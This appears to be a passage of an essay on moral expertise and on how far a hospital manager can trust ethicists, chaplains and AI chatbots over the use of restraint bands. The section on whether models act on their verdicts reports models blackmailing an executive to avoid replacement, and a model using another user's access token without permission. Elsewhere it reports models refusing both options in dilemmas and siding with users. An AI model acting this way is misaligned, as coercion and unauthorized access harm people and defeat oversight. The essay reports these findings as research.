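Tobia and colleagues cite work by Schwitzgebel suggesting that ethicists behave no more ethically than non-ethicists, and a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust in which philosophers didn't believe that ethicists behaved substantially better than other philosophers. One might expect ethicists to act better if they could see more clearly what is right.

This finding is weaker evidence about their judgment than it may seem. A doctor who smokes can know exactly what smoking does to people. Most everyday lapses, such as breaking a promise, are also acts that nearly everyone recognises as wrong, so an ethicist who judged hard cases unusually well would have few chances to show it. But the finding does mean that the manager can't assume that studying ethics has made someone good and then trust her judgment because she is good.

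Conduct is more useful as evidence of a person's biases. Someone who behaves badly has a motive to believe such behaviour is fine. If a nurse regularly skips serving her patients' meals to finish early, her manager has reason to discount her view that patients don't mind, whatever her qualifications.

### Moral exemplars

Perhaps the manager should look for someone whose life others admire. If McDowell is right about kindness, such a person wouldn't need a moral theory. Suppose a nurse who retired last year was known throughout the hospital for her kindness. Patients asked for her by name, and she once reported her own mistake with a drug when nobody else would have found out.

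A woman known for good moral judgment does well on clear cases, since that is how she got her reputation. Reporting the mistake is also good evidence of her judgment, because she had a motive to convince herself that it was too small to mention. She may be less good at giving reasons. If she says only that she "wouldn't like to see him tied", the manager has little to check, though that doesn't make her wrong.

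Moral experts are hard to identify because people choose exemplars by the standards they already have. A ward that values speed will admire the nurse who gets everyone fed by half past twelve, and a slaveholding society can admire a master for treating his slaves gently. If the veteran's colleagues nominate her as the kindest person they know, this may show only that they see the bands as she does. Admiration from people with different interests is better evidence, so it matters that the retired nurse's patients admired her too. But her kindness to patients doesn't show that she would share out the holiday rota fairly.

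### Religious authorities

A hospital chaplain could claim moral authority without claiming to be more perceptive than anyone else. She might say that her training equips her to pass on what God has revealed about right and wrong, or what her tradition preserves of the moral lessons learned by generations of believers.

This makes the credentials problem much easier for a manager who shares her faith. He can check whether she holds the office she claims and whether she is reporting her tradition's teaching accurately. But he still needs a reason to think that the tradition's moral teaching is correct. Good independent grounds for believing in the revelation would give him one. Those grounds would have to come from theology or history, since none of the checks described above could establish them.

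A manager who doesn't share the chaplain's faith has only those checks. A long history gives a tradition time to discover its mistakes, but people who learn from the same texts and teachers can also repeat mistakes for centuries. Slaveholders, for example, found arguments for slavery in scripture. Chaplains from two traditions may also contradict each other about the bands, each fully supported by their own tradition. The manager can still listen to either of them as he would to anyone else. A chaplain who has sat with dying patients for thirty years may know more about fear than he does, and her experience is worth hearing about even if her theology is false.

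### Clinical ethics consultants

Many hospitals have clinical ethicists, who advise staff, patients and families on difficult decisions. They make a fairly modest case for their own expertise. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, written by practitioners, lists points on which they agree. Patients can decide for themselves only if they have capacity, the ability to understand and make the decision in question. Patients with capacity are allowed to make bad decisions or refuse all treatment. Someone who decides on a patient's behalf should "speak the patient's voice". The practitioners add that much ethical uncertainty in hospitals comes from factual or clinical uncertainty, such as whether a patient is in pain, or whether instructions he wrote years ago still reflect what he wants.

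This describes the ward quite well. A consultant would probably start by asking whether anyone had assessed the man's capacity, who speaks for him, and what he used to say about being held down. The manager might not have thought of any of these questions. The manager can also check much of the consultant's work, because another clinician can repeat the capacity assessment and the man's daughter can say whether the consultant has understood him.

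Agreement among consultants is weaker evidence that their moral principles are correct. They may agree because they learned the same rules, like the nurses who trained on one ward. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, the manager could identify an expert only by first working out which theory is best, or by finding someone who can, which raises the credentials problem again. The practitioners reply that their competence doesn't depend on this debate. That seems right about the competence they describe. It would be harder to defend if a consultant settled the facts and the man's wishes as far as anyone can, then announced that the man's fear outweighs the risk of a fall and expected the manager to take her word for it.

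*Are there moral experts*, an interview with McGrath, uses the term "pure moral expert" for someone whose expertise is in morality itself, and asks whether bioethicists' training and credentials give anyone reason to treat them as pure moral experts. It compares this with treating someone as an expert in cardiology or mountaineering. A cardiologist's certificate is informative because her examiners could find out what happens to hearts, but someone examining a bioethicist on a moral question has no similar way to find out the answer.

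### Arguing well, knowing the ward and seeing what is wrong

Someone can argue well about morality without perceiving it accurately, and can know everything about a hospital without doing either. There is reasonably good evidence that philosophers are skilled at argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn, in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers, and a later study in which philosophers did better on simple maths problems where people's first answer is often wrong. These results don't show that philosophical training improves reasoning, because people who already reason well may be more likely to study philosophy. Either way, a philosopher is a sensible person for the manager to ask if he wants someone to find the flaw in his argument for the bands.

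He can also identify people who know the ward, the law or the patient, because others can check that knowledge. It often improves moral judgments by correcting the factual beliefs behind them.

The evidence for unusually accurate moral intuition is much weaker. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two forms that philosophers' intuitive expertise might take. They might judge cases far better than laypeople across the board, or they might only be more resistant to bias. He concludes that the kind of expertise the defence needs is "largely a myth". However, most of the studies test resistance to bias and nearly all use written cases, so they are poor evidence about whether some people are better at seeing cruelty in front of them. Some people probably are, given how much people differ in what they notice, but nobody has a test that identifies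 them across moral questions in general.

For this decision, the manager only needs someone who is more likely than he is to be right about the bands. That isn't a hard standard to meet, because he has a stake in them himself. If the new nurse does well on clear cases, is right about the things he can check and has nothing to gain from her answer, he has a fair reason to give her view more weight than his own. He would need to assess her again before relying on her view of how the hospital should divide its budget between cancer patients and premature babies.

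## How reliable the moral judgments of language models are

The manager could also ask a chatbot. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model has no rota to fill and will answer in seconds, with reasons, but it has only his description of the ward to go on. Researchers have given such models many of the tests they use on people, so he can learn something about how far to trust the answer.

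### Where a model's verdicts come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes novels, court judgments, sermons and arguments on internet forums. That text contains abolitionists' arguments against slavery and slaveholders' replies, and this stage of training rewards the model for predicting both.

Developers then have people or other models rate the model's answers, and adjust the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that rate highly. An answer can rate highly because it is right, but also because it is polite, cautious or flattering.

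Some developers also write down the values they want a model to have and train it on the document. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with "interest, rigor, and humility" and to hold "calibrated uncertainty" across different ethical views instead of adopting one. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, even when ethical inquiry leads to an unusual conclusion.

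Uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims held with 80% confidence are true. This is as hard to check for a model's moral judgments as for a person's. So the manager can learn from the constitution what Anthropic is aiming for, but he needs other evidence to judge whether Anthropic has succeeded.

### Saying no to both questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to PsyPost, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. People often show omission bias, judging harm caused by acting more severely than harm allowed by doing nothing. The models showed this bias more strongly than the people.

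Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no". A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the manager asks whether to use the bands and when he asks whether to leave them off. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. 404 Media quotes their warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

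Those models are now old, but later ones show omission bias too. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 scenarios in two versions each. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. A friend could kill it humanely and is waiting to be told. In the other version, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver stops him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping the friend. The table shows how often five models favoured the same outcome in both versions:

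| Model | Same outcome in both | Inaction in both | Action in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 44% | 55% | 1% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 82% | 18% | under 1% |

If the two versions of a scenario don't differ morally, average accuracy can be at most about 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Gemma 3 12B, by the same calculation as in the car-sale experiment. These scenarios are harder than most, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. On a random sample that included the discarded scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both versions 8% of the time, compared with 18% on the harder scenarios.

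The versions may also differ morally. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who holds this view could consistently refuse to order a killing and also refuse to interfere with somebody else's. So some answers that Lee and colleagues count as biased may be defensible.

They also tested whether instructions could reduce the bias, using eight models, excluding Grok and Claude. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the average rate of double inaction from 30% to 14%, although double action rose from 6% to 14%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised double inaction to 40%. This is surprising, since the litigants in the motorcycle experiment became less biased when they listed the weaknesses in their own case. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has produced an answer, its later reasoning may rationalise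 it. If so, the manager should ask for the considerations on each side before asking for a verdict.

### What moves the answer

A model that answers "no" to two opposite questions may be biased toward the word "no", toward the last option, or toward rejecting things. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty dilemmas. The trials varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

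Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest effect, with its extended reasoning switched off. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible), the combined effect on its answers was 0.91. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and the position of the options for the rest. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, showed almost no bias on the usual test, in which Huang reversed the question. But with neutral labels and every order balanced, it favoured whichever option affirmed the question, approving when asked about approving and opposing when asked about opposing. This bias was 0.42, the largest of its kind in the study.

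Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at its highest reasoning setting, but several with reasoning switched off. All ten models showed at least one statistically significant effect, though with so many comparisons a few of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

The biases mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, and vanished when it strongly favoured one side. This fits Demaree-Cotton's explanation of framing effects in people. The manager's case is close, so the biases are likely to matter there.

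He can avoid much of the problem by not asking for a yes or no answer. When Huang let models say in their own words what they would do, about 97.5% of the answers committed to one side. These verdicts also agreed well with ratings that the same models gave on a numerical scale (a typical correlation of 0.87). But Huang kept the story the same, so this doesn't show that the answers would stay the same if the case were described differently.

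Other changes to the prompt can also affect models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could shift when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Incidental disgust has a much weaker effect on people's moral judgments than psychologists once thought, so models may be less steady than people in this respect.

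### Whose values the answers match

A model could give consistent answers that reflect one culture's outlook. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from international opinion surveys to a model built by Anthropic. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, it gave answers closer to that country's, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

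A model's moral judgment can still change with the language of the question. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 moral dilemmas in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 was the most consistent across languages, while the other two showed marked biases outside English. If a nurse asks about the bands in Hindi and the manager asks in English, they could get different answers solely because of the language.

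Developers have replaced all of these models several times since, so the results are weak evidence of how large the skew is today. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) also cites research suggesting that most models reflect mainly Western moral principles and handle other outlooks poorly.

A model can match a population's opinions and still be wrong. If it learned one society's outlook, it is likely to share that society's mistakes, like the nurses who trained on one ward.

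### Siding with the user

A model gains nothing if the manager keeps the bands, but its training may have rewarded answers that please the person asking. Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, can distort verdicts much as self-interest does.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy in eleven models, including GPT-4o, with the ELEPHANT benchmark. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models were given the same conflict from each side, in 48% of cases they told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. In those cases the models favoured whichever side was asking, unlike the people in the motorcycle experiment, who favoured the side they were on.

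This limits how strongly the model's approval supports a user's belief that he is right. Suppose exactly one party to each conflict is in the wrong, and the model is always correct except in the 48% of cases where it reassures both. It then approves of every user who is right and 48% of those who are wrong. If the manager starts out 50% confident that he is right, the model's approval should raise his confidence to only about 68%, and any other errors would lower that figure. Criticism from the model would be much stronger evidence, for the same reason that a verdict against the manager's own interest is.

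He can reduce the problem by describing the mealtimes without revealing which side he is on, or by asking once as himself and once as the patient's daughter. If the model reassures him both times, he has learned very little about the bands.

### How well models reason about a case

The tests described so far can expose errors without an answer key. Benchmarks that score a model's moral reasoning need one, and they use different standards for a good answer.

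For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote lists of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Zhu and Lazar report that free-form answers from thirteen models scored between 63% and 75% on these lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists, as the philosophers had, the lists from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had included.

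They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of them for breaking the benchmark's rule that points should apply to most good answers. After models rewrote the flagged points, the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

This is good evidence that models can name the considerations that matter in a written case, but weaker evidence that they reason well about them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so the measure barely separates weak models from strong ones. Letting one model decide which of the philosophers' demands were excessive is also questionable, since a philosopher who asked for a solution both "suitable and humane" may have wanted both. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. They also point out that no humans did the original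 task, so we can't tell whether scores of about 60% are better or worse than a person's.

The manager already has most of the points that such a list would contain, including falls, fear and consent, but he lacks a way to weigh them.

Galatolo and colleagues tested something closer to this with AMAeval, a benchmark for models that help people think through moral problems. The model first has to work out what an abstract value, such as care, requires in a particular situation, and then judge whether an act meets that requirement. On the ward, the first step is the difficult one, because the nurses disagree about whether care requires keeping the man safe from falls or letting him get up when he is frightened.

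All 18 openly available models tested were worse at the first step than at the second. The best model at rating first-step attempts written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with human judges only 42% of the time. On the second step, the best model agreed 71% of the time. The judges came from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education, and they agreed with one another reasonably well but far from perfectly. A model that disagreed with them may sometimes have had the better interpretation.

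The benchmark also scored reasoning that the models wrote themselves, and some models reached 95% or more on the second step. But a trained classifier assigned these scores, and in tests it agreed with the human judges only about 75% of the time. The high scores may therefore partly reflect how well a model's writing style suits the classifier. The study did not include models designed to reason at length, which might do better.

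### Noticing harm without saying "leave"

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, used a very different standard. He took 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared the highest-voted suitable reply to each with advice from DeepSeek v3.2, Ministral 8B, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the people did, but were much less likely to tell someone to leave.

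The gap was widest in 153 posts where commenters strongly agreed, many of them about abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. Van Nuenen counted words that suggested leaving or staying. In the top human replies, 87% of these words suggested leaving, compared with 34–57% for the models. On average, the models' rate was about half the human rate. In one post, a woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The person who wrote the top reply called it abuse and told her to leave. One model's output was a question about whether she had tried talking openly about her feelings.

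This gap is so large partly because he selected threads in which at least 70% of the comments used the language of leaving, so the top replies were bound to score highly. A better comparison uses 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm. On those posts, the human figure was 64% and the models' was 39%. Failure to notice the harm can't explain this difference, because the models had already labelled it.

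Van Nuenen rightly doesn't treat the forum's advice as correct. Its voters reward certainty, hear only one side of the story, and can't check whether the writer has anywhere to go. They also agree most readily when a story fits a familiar pattern. Still, if someone really is in danger, advice to talk it over could do serious harm. The models' caution didn't fall much when the case seemed clearer, though we can't tell from this how often they were wrong. Van Nuenen chose the four models partly because they were cheap to run, and the most advanced models may behave differently.

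Asking the models to reply like a commenter on the forum closed 38% of the gap in advice to leave, so at least some of their reluctance came from a default style rather than an inability to give firmer advice. A mild answer to the manager about the bands is therefore weak evidence that the wrong is mild.

### Moral talk without moral reasoning

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that tests like these mostly measure moral performance, meaning whether a model's answers are acceptable. Moral competence also requires the model to give those answers because of the considerations that make them right. The paper identifies three obstacles to testing for moral competence.

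The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce the moral talk in its training text without reasoning about the case. A good answer to a runaway trolley case is weak evidence of reasoning, because philosophers have published so many answers to it. The roadmap recommends unfamiliar cases that resemble a well-known wrong but differ in morally relevant ways, such as a man donating sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A model that only matches patterns might reject this as incest, whereas one that responds to the relevant features would take into account things like the child's place in the family.

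Moral multidimensionality is the problem that many considerations can matter at once, and a small change in one can alter the verdict. Researchers therefore need to vary the details of a case and see whether the model's answer changes when it should. The manager tests the new nurse in the same way by trying different fastenings.

The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. People in different cultures and professions can reasonably hold different moral views, so a single answer key may mark a defensible answer as wrong. Accepting every answer that someone would defend doesn't solve this, because a model would then almost never fail.

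Whether a model is reasoning matters even to someone who only wants correct verdicts, because how it arrives at its answers affects how far a good record extends. If it is repeating what people have written about restraint, it may do well on common cases and fail on an unusual one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that how well a system performs and what capacities produce that performance are separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

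Nearly all of these tests also begin with a written description, so a person has already decided which details to include. The tests therefore leave out much of moral perception in the wider sense. The manager may omit the plucking at the knot because he has never noticed it, and the model can't detect it from his description. Zhu and Lazar cite a study of first-person video in which the best models were far worse than people at understanding which social norms applied.

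### Whether models act on their verdicts

A language model that can send emails, use passwords or change records can do wrong as well as make moral judgments. The judgments it states don't reliably predict what it will do with these tools.

The clearest evidence that models can recognise an act as wrong and still do it comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave sixteen models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the 96% rate is a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary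 use.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes took risky steps during ordinary work without asking permission. In one case, it lacked the login it needed and used an access token it had found that belonged to another user. A model that did this might well condemn the same act if someone described it and asked whether it was wrong.

One likely reason for the gap is that a question about right and wrong makes the moral issue the whole task, while a request to finish a job directs the model towards finishing it. Training models to complete tasks can also reward getting round obstacles. People show a similar gap, since ethicists seem to behave no better than their colleagues. But people usually have to answer for what they do, and the manager can ask a nurse's colleagues how the nurse has behaved over many years. Asking a model whether it would respect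 patients' privacy won't tell him how it would act with access to the ward's records, so he needs evidence from tests in which it had that access.

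## Whether to treat an AI system as a moral authority

If the manager asks a chatbot about the bands, his view will probably shift towards whatever answer it gives. Experiments suggest that people do this even when they have little reason to think the advice is good.

### What people do with a model's advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

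In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read generous advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more generous than people who read selfish advice. The label made no significant difference, although participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT.

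The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. Each of 490 people judged a dilemma, asked a system called AdviceAI some other questions, then read its advice on the dilemma and judged the dilemma again. About half used a version set up to give useless answers. One participant, who asked it about teammates who don't do their share, was told to try daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version's advice about 71 points worse than the useful version's. But when AdviceAI then gave plausible reasons for the selfish option in the dilemma, people moved about 18 points towards that option, whichever version they had used.

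In the third experiment, 663 people received advice to act selfishly, with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Advice without reasons, lengthened by restating the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Absurd reasons, such as that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward, moved people 7 points away from the selfish option.

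Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to it if it "seems good enough". They hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so they treat that result cautiously. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from good reasons, and its case, a promise about a laptop, has lower stakes than tying someone to a chair. However, they report that Krügel and colleagues independently found much the same in a dilemma about sacrificing a life, where adding a short justification did not make the advice more persuasive.

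Rejecting only advice that looks silly is a weak safeguard. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and gives obviously silly reasons for 5 of its 20 mistakes. A user who decides those 5 cases independently, with 70% accuracy, and follows the model in the rest will be right in about 83 or 84 cases, because they still accept the other 15 mistakes. If a more fluent model gave plausible reasons for all 20 mistakes, the user would accept all of them.

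### Trust, preference and persuasion

People often say they distrust moral advice from machines but follow it anyway. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more, but still shifted their judgments towards the artificial adviser's, especially when its advice appealed to duties rather than to the best overall outcome. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a researcher behind a related study says that trust depends partly on whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. Distrust of an AI's moral advice may therefore be no better a guide to its accuracy than trust.

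When people don't know who wrote moral advice, they often prefer an AI's. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes a study in which researchers at the Wharton business school compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, and experienced professionals couldn't tell which was more useful. Landes and colleagues also cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that people rated a model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's.

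These ratings measure how good the advice seemed. Appiah himself suggested that the model was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". That would explain why people liked its advice, but it wouldn't show that the advice was right. In 1750, an adviser that gave the average British opinion would have pleased most of its readers, even though it would have been wrong about slavery.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans in total. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. This was mostly because they sought more moral advice from non-religious sources in general. A tendency to see chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for only about a fifth of the link. In the second survey, religious practice no longer clearly predicted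 that tendency once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. The surveys can't show that religion causes people to consult chatbots, and people who ask for advice don't always take it.

AI systems can also be more persuasive than skilled people. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

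But being persuaded is evidence for a conclusion only if it happens more often when the conclusion is true. In the laptop dilemma, the same model wrote the case for keeping the promise and the case for breaking it, and in the second experiment each argument moved people toward the side it supported. From being persuaded alone, a reader would learn almost nothing about what the seller should do. A model's recommendation could still be evidence if the model had a good record of recommending the right side, but the eloquence of its argument wouldn't add to that evidence.

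### The case for deferring

The best argument for deferring to an AI system starts from how poor human moral judgment can be. Philosophers have long imagined an ideal observer who knows all the relevant non-moral facts, has no stake in the outcome, and judges calmly and consistently. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu applied the idea to machines in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018).

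*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) proposes an AI adviser that lets the user choose a set of moral values, within limits that moral experts have built in. The adviser then works out what those values recommend in a particular case and warns the user about biases that may be distorting his judgment. This could help because people overlook relevant information, react to whatever moves them most, and sometimes fail to do what they already believe is right.

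On the ward, such an adviser could draw on the research on restraint, the record of falls and the patients' histories, with no stake in the answer. It could answer a junior nurse's questions at night, when nobody else is free or she is afraid to ask the veteran. The alternative may be a short-staffed manager rather than a wise friend, and the shortage would make his favourable impression of restraint nearly worthless as evidence. If the adviser were right more often than he is, Enoch's argument for reducing the risk of wronging others would support following it, as it would support following a better human judge.

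This argument shows why a good artificial adviser would be worth having, but current models fall well short of the ideal observer. Although they are patient and have broad information, all they have about the man in the chair is what somebody tells them, and their training can reward agreement with the user. An adviser can also be close to ideal in most respects and still be far from the right answer. For example, an adviser that had every fact about the ward except that the man plucks at his knot might be confidently wrong.

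### One mistake on every ward

Suppose 1,000 wards each consult a different adviser about the bands, and each adviser is independently right 80% of the time. About 800 wards will get the right answer, almost certainly between 750 and 850. If all the wards instead consult one model that is also right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer, there is an 80% chance that every ward is right and a 20% chance that every ward is wrong.

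The expected number of mistakes is 200 either way. But if every ward makes the same mistake, nobody can discover it by comparing results between wards. A nurse who objects can appeal only to people who have received the same advice.

A very large number of people could share an AI system's mistake. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports a possible example of a shared slant. Researchers from a group of faith-based universities found that AI systems encouraged users to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with clergy. A counsellor with this habit would affect only her own clients. The researchers have an obvious stake in the subject, though they don't want models to push religion on people who haven't shown interest in it.

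Defenders of AI advice can reply that a shared mistake is easier to correct. Once somebody finds it, the developer can change the model for every ward at once, whereas somebody would have to persuade 200 mistaken advisers separately. If the model were right 90% of the time, switching to it would also halve the expected number of mistakes. And people already share errors across whole societies, as the history of slavery shows.

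This is a good reply about mistakes that somebody notices, but some people have to keep judging for themselves to notice them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that everyone owes their community their own moral reasoning, and that people who merely defer are free-riding on others' efforts. One manager could probably defer without much harm to that shared effort, but if every manager did, the model's errors would be much harder to find.

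### Who controls the values

A model has no stake in the manager's staff budget, but a company selling it to hospitals wants them to keep buying, and regularly advising managers to hire more nurses might hurt sales. The company can also change the model's values for every user in a single update, which no one could do to the ward's nurses. An AI system can also influence people without appearing to advise them. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which an AI writing assistant shifted users' views on social issues by suggesting biased completions for their sentences.

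Human advisers have employers too, such as the hospital that pays a clinical ethicist or the church a chaplain answers to. A developer that publishes the values it wants its model to have, as Anthropic has done, at least lets outsiders compare them with the model's behaviour. Users can also consult models from rival companies, though this is a weaker safeguard if the companies train on similar text and want to please similar customers.

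Giubilini and Savulescu propose letting users choose an AI adviser's values, which takes some control away from the developer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that such an adviser is useful only to people whose values are already right, and that it does little to make users question their values. A slaveholder could choose values that permit slavery and receive advice consistent with them. Limits written by moral experts might prevent this, but someone would first have to identify the experts.

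An AI adviser can inherit the mistakes of whoever chose its values, whether that was users, experts or the company. Its advice can still be useful, but the manager should want to know who chose the values, what they gain from the answer, and whether anyone independent can test the result.

### Checking the advice, and staying able to check it

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that familiar worries about deferring to experts become worse with AI. An expert who doesn't know enough about a question may hesitate or contradict herself, and other people can often follow her reasoning. An AI system may give no such signs, and its success in other areas can make it seem infallible. Lange is writing about AI systems in general, and language models can produce expressions of doubt, but these help only if they are more common when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

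Models are easier to test than people in some respects. The manager could put the same case to a model in fifty different wordings, starting a new conversation each time, whereas a nurse would remember the question and soon lose patience. But repeating a case this way mostly reveals inconsistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A new version may also behave differently, which makes the old version's record less informative.

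Users also have to pay attention to an AI system's record. Participants in the AdviceAI experiment had just seen the system give absurd advice, and it made no significant difference. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports similar behaviour in a study of decisions made with AI. People tended to adopt the AI's answers without thinking critically, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

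Relying on a model could also weaken the skills people need to check it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this with satellite navigation, which can leave people worse at finding their own way. If an adviser only gives instructions, a user who loses access to it is no better at moral judgment than before, and may be worse from lack of practice. They consider losing moral skills worse than forgetting how to read a map, because they think moral skills are valuable in themselves and part of being human.

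The evidence that this happens with morality is mostly by analogy, and other analogies suggest the opposite. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also mention research in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI systems played. The manager could likewise learn from a model if its advice drew his attention to something he had missed. Even if he learned nothing, Enoch's point about the patient's fear would still be a reason to follow good advice.

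But on the ward, the manager's loss of moral skill would also make the model's advice worse. If he stops looking at patients because he expects the model to judge for him, he will have less to tell it, and its answers will get worse even though the model hasn't changed.

### Whether a person has to decide

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that it can be unjust to let a machine make decisions about people's most basic interests, especially life and liberty, even if human experts agree that its decisions are right. In her view, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own these decisions. She thinks people are responsible for one another, partly because they are vulnerable in the same ways, and that handing such decisions to machines gives up that responsibility. This concern is more basic than the need to have someone to blame for mistakes.

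Tying a man to a chair restricts his liberty, so her argument plausibly applies to the bands. One reply is that the man should care more about accuracy than about who decides. Suppose a machine would wrongly restrain 5 patients in 100 and the manager would wrongly restrain 15. The 10 patients the machine would spare have a strong complaint against a rule that leaves the decision to the manager. The manager may not show them much respect anyway if he signs the form without visiting the ward.

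Susienka could answer that a careless manager should take more care, not pass the decision to something else. That is right, but patients would suffer while he improved. Her argument is therefore strongest when a person can decide about as well as the machine, or can use its advice to do so. It gives no reason to ignore the advice. A manager who reads the model's output, goes to see the man, and explains the decision to his daughter is still responsible for it, while one who approves every recommendation unread is only formally responsible.

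None of this gives the model practical authority, just as being right didn't give it to the new nurse. The hospital could instruct staff to follow the model's recommendations, but the instruction would come from the hospital, which would have to justify it to patients.

### Three ways to use the answer

Suppose the model's output is that the bands are acceptable because they prevent falls. The manager could use it in different ways:

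| Role of the advice | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| **Replacement** | Accepts the verdict and stops weighing falls against fear himself |
| **Evidence** | Becomes somewhat more confident in the bands, but still counts the new nurse's objection and what he has seen |
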